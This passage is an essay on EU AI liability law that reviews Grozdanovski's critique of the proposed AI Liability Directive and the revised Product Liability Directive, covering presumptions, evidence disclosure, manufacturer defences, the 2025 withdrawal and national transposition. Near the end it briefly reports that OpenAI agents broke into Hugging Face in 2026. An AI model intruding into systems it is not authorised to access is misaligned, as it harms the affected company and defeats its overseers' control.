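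Grozdanovski makes a similar mistake about Article 4(4). It allows the defendant to prevent the presumption from applying, but he presents it as another case where claimants have it easier because they can rely on public expert reports. A report showing that the asylum system is biased might help the applicants prove causation, but the authority could also cite it to argue that the applicants don't need the presumption.

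Hacker calls the extra condition for systems outside the high-risk category unjustified where such a system is just as opaque and as risky for the individual as a high-risk one. Kullas and Harta add that nobody can tell what "excessively" difficult means. Under the recitals, though, the claimant need not explain how the system works or why its workings make her case harder to prove.

### Defendants who cannot explain their own systems

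Grozdanovski is more persuasive about defendants, whom he calls the forgotten actors in AI liability trials. The proposal assumes that whoever must comply with the AI Act also has the evidence. But a recruiter may use software with a bias that neither the recruiter nor the programmer understands. The recruiter could rebut both presumptions, under Articles 3(5) and 4(7), but that right is of little use if the recruiter cannot find out what happened, and Article 3 lets only claimants ask for disclosure. Grozdanovski therefore wants defendants to have access to evidence too, and asks whether they should be able to call for independent experts to reverse-engineer an output. He leaves open whether courts would read such a right into the rules.

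Kullas and Harta agree that one-sided disclosure violates equality of arms. They note that the directives on competition damages and representative actions let defendants request evidence as well. They especially criticize Article 4(4), which requires the defendant to prove what evidence and expertise the claimant can access, something the claimant knows far better.

A right to see the claimant's documents would solve that problem, but it would not help the asylum authority, which needs the provider's model. To help the authority, the right would have to cover evidence held by third parties, as the one in the representative actions directive does. Fairness is a good reason to grant the defendant that right, but a weaker reason to excuse it from liability if nobody can explain the output even with that evidence. By that stage the defendant has breached a duty or disobeyed a court. It also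 chose to use the system, and the applicants had no say in that decision.

### Presume less or presume more?

Grozdanovski advises those applying the two directives to "presume less, prove more, and more effectively". He admires the fact-finding in *US v. Coscia*, an American case about a trading algorithm that could be used for spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead the market). As he tells it, the court demanded proof until it found a human culprit, and the programmers' testimony about the instructions they had received implicated the user. But *Coscia* was a criminal case about a trader's intent, and the programmers knew what he had asked for. Nobody could give such testimony about a bias that a neural network picked up from its data.

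When proof is unavailable, presuming less disadvantages the claimant. Without the presumption of causation, Ms Smith would lose because she bears the burden of proof, and the court would know no more about why the software picked her.

The presumption might produce some of the explanations that Grozdanovski wants. To rebut it, the developer would have to show that the unbalanced training data could not have caused the error. It could retrain the software on balanced images and see whether it still picked Ms Smith, and, as Hacker notes, the developer would then pay for the experts. Hacker insists that courts should not accept the bare reply that every model makes some mistakes, since that would defeat the presumption in every case. The developer might still decide that paying Ms Smith is cheaper than investigating. She would then be compensated, but Grozdanovski is right to worry that nobody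 would learn what caused the error.

Hacker would move in the opposite direction from Grozdanovski and strengthen the two directives, which he calls "half-hearted". His main worry about Article 4 is that it helps a claimant only after she has established a breach. Unless the defendant defies a court order, Ms Smith must pay an expert to search the training data before she knows whether there is anything to find. Hacker would let courts presume a breach on more grounds, including an obvious malfunction. That would help Ms Smith, because the software obviously picked the wrong woman. It would help a refused loan applicant less, since there is no true credit score to compare hers with.

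In the longer term, Hacker would treat high-risk systems differently according to whether society accepts that they cause some harm. Self-driving cars and medical AI should not harm anyone, so he would make companies liable for them without proof of fault. Credit scoring unavoidably harms some people by ranking and rejecting them, so he would instead apply rebuttable presumptions of fault or defectiveness and of causation. In Grozdanovski's loan example, the company would then have to show that a bias did not cause the refusal, which it probably could not do without a post hoc explanation.

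## The revised Product Liability Directive and the 2025 withdrawal

Product liability claimants do not have to prove fault, but it can be just as hard to prove that an AI system was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), therefore has its own disclosure rule and presumptions. Grozdanovski analysed them in Articles 8 to 10 of the 2022 draft. They are now in Articles 9 to 11, and in several places the final text weakens his criticism.

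### Defects, disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 7, courts decide whether a product is defective by what the law requires and what the public at large may expect, so a claimant's unusually high expectations are irrelevant. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under the recitals in the Council of the European Union's final text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer can therefore be liable even if it obeyed every rule, which contradicts Grozdanovski's claim that both directives treat a breach of the AI Act or similar rules as the only possible source of harm.

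Article 9 of the revised directive lets a claimant obtain relevant evidence from the defendant once she has sued and made her claim plausible. It applies to any product, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have allowed disclosure only for high-risk systems. It does not cover requests from people still deciding whether to sue or evidence held by third parties, both of which the revised directive leaves to national law.

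The final text partly provides for the explanations that Grozdanovski wants. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. Article 9(6) also lets a court require the defendant to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. After a crash, a carmaker might have to turn raw sensor logs into a readable account of what the car detected and did, which would be part of a post hoc explanation. But the directive does not clearly oblige the carmaker to experiment on the model, for example to find out whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian in a lighter coat.

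Article 9(2) also gives defendants a right to evidence, as Grozdanovski had wanted. A manufacturer could use it to find out whether the claimant ignored a security update, since her negligence can reduce her compensation. However, the right covers only evidence that the claimant has, so an importer who is liable for a foreign manufacturer's product cannot use it to get access to the manufacturer's model.

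Article 10 requires courts to presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

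The recitals apply the presumption about safety requirements to products that lack the logging functions required by law. A manufacturer therefore cannot protect itself by building a system that keeps no records. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused her damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

Article 10(4) adds a presumption for technically difficult cases. Suppose software for reading medical scans misses a patient's tumour. The malfunction is not obvious, because even good software misses some tumours. If she still faces excessive difficulties proving the defect after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, she needs to show only that the software was likely to be defective. She might use a study in which it missed far more tumours in patients like her than comparable programs did. The court must then presume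 the defect, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. If the difficulty is in proving causation, she can likewise show that the defect was a likely cause. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulties and don't require her to explain how the system works.

Grozdanovski leaves this rule out of his list of presumptions. He quotes the recital behind the draft version, but only when discussing defendants, as a sign that the directive gives them more attention. The omission is serious because no other rule in the directive deals so directly with opaque AI. The rule doesn't fully answer his complaint, however, since the patient could win without anyone learning why the software missed her tumour.

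### Obvious malfunctions and the Arkansas patients

Grozdanovski doubts that claimants can make much use of the rule on obvious malfunctions. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, and he asks when an AI system would ever fail so obviously. He adds that the harm becomes visible only once it has happened. But this is equally true of the bottle, and people sue over defective products only after some damage has occurred.

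His doubt is justified for some systems. A court can see that something went wrong when a delivery robot drives into a queue of people, but not when a system misses a patient's tumour or gives a loan applicant a low credit score, because the court doesn't know what the right output would have been. The patient can invoke Article 10(4), but the loan applicant has no claim under the directive.

Grozdanovski uses *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a 2017 Arkansas Supreme Court case, as an example of harm that was plain to see. The case concerned people with low incomes and serious disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours of care. The department then introduced an algorithm that used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers,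 and the nurses could not change the placement. Some patients went without food, stayed in soiled clothes or missed treatments, and their health got worse.

Grozdanovski attributes the harm to the department's decision to make the algorithm's output binding. He says nobody in the case felt the need to ask whether the system met technical standards. That is a fair objection to a law that looks for fault mainly in such standards. But the claimants did accuse the department of breaking the Administrative Procedure Act. The ruling also upheld only a temporary restraining order, for which the patients had to show a risk of harm that money could not repair, and did not settle who should pay damages.

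The case would also be difficult under EU law. Worsening health counts as personal injury, so a patient could sue the software's manufacturer and argue that its design was unsafe for people who depend heavily on care. But the order that bound the nurses was not a defect in the software. The revised directive does not make the department liable for using a product unless it developed or substantially modified the system. If it did neither, the patient would have to prove that the department was at fault, which the AI Liability Directive was supposed to make easier. That directive's exclusion of systems that only advise a human would not have applied, because the nurses had no decision left to make.

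### The Boston Scientific pacemakers

Grozdanovski's other main criticism concerns *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13), a 2015 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The company's quality checks had found that batteries in some of its pacemakers might run out early and without warning. Doctors replaced the devices, and a German insurer sued for the costs. The Court held that patients may expect particularly high safety from such devices. If a series may have a defect, a court can therefore classify every device in it as defective, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty.

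Grozdanovski finds this plausible for pacemakers, which are produced in a standardised way and all do the same job. He thinks it works poorly for AI. A biometric system might show a racial bias when it screens asylum seekers, but no bias, or a different one, when the police use it for surveillance. He also asks whether the Court would call COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, defective because studies had found a risk of bias. He thinks this would go too far, although he admits that the Court accepted a mere risk in *Boston Scientific*.

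In one respect the ruling fits software better than pacemakers. Copies of the same version of a program are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them, whereas batteries from the same factory can differ. But the copies can receive different data, which can change the chance that the flaw will do harm. The biometric system may have the same bias in both settings even if it shows in only one. Grozdanovski's objection is therefore stronger on causation, because the claimant would still have to link the flaw to her harm. It is also stronger for systems that keep learning after sale, since their copies diverge and soon can't usefully be treated as a series.

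The recitals of the revised directive adopt the *Boston Scientific* rule cautiously. They introduce it with the example of life-sustaining medical devices and require prior proof that a product from the same series is defective. A few studies suggesting a risk of bias would probably not meet that requirement.

### What manufacturers can plead

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Grozdanovski expects companies to use this defence by showing that they followed the AI Act and had reason to think their system was safe. The recitals rule this out by limiting the defence to defects caused by the legal requirement itself. A carmaker could use the defence if the law required the faulty brake setting, but could not rely on having passed every inspection.

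A manufacturer can also argue in its defence that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Grozdanovski notes that a company would have to open the black box to prove this about a bias. The final EU text excludes this defence when the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, which under the recitals includes machine-learning algorithms. A company that can still update its system therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that the system learned dangerous behaviour after release.

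The defence most likely to matter for AI is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. Post hoc explanations would be useful evidence against this defence, since a defect they can reveal is discoverable. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude it. Finland will do so, and Hungary limits the defence for medicines, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national legislation, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

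### A late start

The revised directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. An older AI system may come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, because under the recitals it then counts as newly placed on the market.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Austria has since published a draft, but on 4 December Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive binds states, not companies,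 so until Austria passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the new presumptions against a manufacturer.

Countries may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's, except where it allows them to, but the national differences that worried Grozdanovski may persist. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts describe "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

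A second delay affects the presumption based on a breach of safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products such as medical devices, where a failure is especially likely to injure someone. Until these duties apply, claimants cannot base a presumption on a breach of them, but they can still rely on other safety laws and on the other presumptions in Article 10, which do not depend on the AI Act.

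The Omnibus's delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would have done more damage to the AI Liability Directive. For providers of these systems, the directive's presumption of causation accepted only breaches of the AI Act as fault, so claimants could not have used it against them until the duties began. Lawmakers can therefore disable a presumption of this kind simply by postponing the duty behind it, which is a practical objection to add to Grozdanovski's.

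### Damage that does not count

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and loss of data not used professionally. Under the recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

Most of Grozdanovski's examples therefore fall outside the directive. The refused loan applicant, the rejected job candidate and the asylum seekers all complain of discrimination. Ms Smith, who lost her home after software mistook her for a robber, would probably fail too, because her loss was financial. A rejected candidate who developed recognised depression might have a claim for the illness and its costs, but not for the job. Even then, she would have to show that the software was unsafe, and she could not sue the employer merely for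 using it.

Grozdanovski nevertheless uses biased credit scoring and biased access to social benefits as examples when he discusses the draft's presumptions. This is the weakest part of his analysis of product liability. His doubts about obvious malfunctions are most convincing for credit scoring, where the directive gives the claimant no claim to prove. The proposed AI Liability Directive, by contrast, could have helped these people where national law gave them a claim for damages.

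### The withdrawal

In its 2025 work programme, adopted that February, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, places the decision within the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. This is compatible with the Commission's stated reason, because a stalled proposal is easier to drop.

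In October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the withdrawal in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, defended the withdrawal, arguing that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

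Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has likewise said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Voss led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal.

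Kokalari and Virkkunen's argument does not answer the complaint about liability, because the fine a provider can face under the AI Act does not compensate a woman refused a loan by a biased system. A better argument against reviving the directive is that it would have helped her rather little, since she would still have had to establish fault under national law. Without it, however, she has no EU disclosure rule made for such claims and must rely on national procedure and on the rights to an explanation in data protection law and the AI Act.

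Van Sparrentak's exploding charger is also an odd example, because the revised Product Liability Directive covers chargers and will cover software as well. Her demand for rules on testing and development points to a gap. Stanciuc recalls that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A company cannot claim under the revised directive for its own losses, and a model still in testing may not yet count as a product on the market, so Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

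### Grozdanovski since the withdrawal

Grozdanovski's published reaction to the withdrawal is a passing mention of the "recently axed" proposal in *Individual safeguards in the era of AI* (2025), a journal special-issue editorial written with De Cooman. The editorial does not discuss the Commission's reasons or suggest what should replace the proposal.

In the editorial, Grozdanovski and De Cooman also make a wider argument relevant to the withdrawal, that people need rights they can invoke themselves, such as a right to an explanation or to evidence, because a system can discriminate even when its provider follows every safety standard in the AI Act. This is more persuasive than Grozdanovski's earlier claim that the directives ignore how systems work, because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading of any article. But the two list the evidence rule in the revised Product Liability Directive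 among these rights without mentioning that discrimination alone doesn't give anyone a claim under it.

Grozdanovski was still unconvinced by the final product liability rules in his book chapter *Procedural fairness and AI liability* (2025), whose title describes both directives as "barely" reinforcing fairness. That October he gave a talk in Madrid, *Enhancing trust through procedural regulation* (2025), whose subtitle links trust to "access to explanations and evidence". In December he gave a public talk on how courts might protect people from harmful AI, *Juger les algorithmes malveillants ?* (2025). Neither talk's title mentions the withdrawal, and he has no known later statement about it.

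His current project aims to establish what evidence litigants need by asking people who work with it. JUST-AI's *KNOW.THY.AI* describes a 48-month plan to consult at least 140 lawyers, courts and AI programmers from the EU, the Council of Europe, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. The researchers will use the answers to rank types of evidence by how much each type proves. They also plan to propose a legal framework of procedural abilities and build a free language-processing tool that checks how much information about an AI system is available in a dispute.

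This could give his theory a much broader basis than a handful of North American cases, but the plan has two weaknesses. The researchers intend to use analysis of variance, which compares the averages of different groups. It can show whether judges value source code more highly than programmers do, but not whether source code helps a court find out what happened. And the list of people to consult includes no one whom an AI system has harmed, which is strange for a theory that starts from what litigants need.

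The project has no known published results yet. In October 2025, the University of Liège was still advertising for a doctoral researcher in computer science to work on it (*Legal and Technical Limits to Judicial Protection in Litigation Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The post was to start that December at the earliest and last four years, so some of the work will probably continue until the end of 2029.
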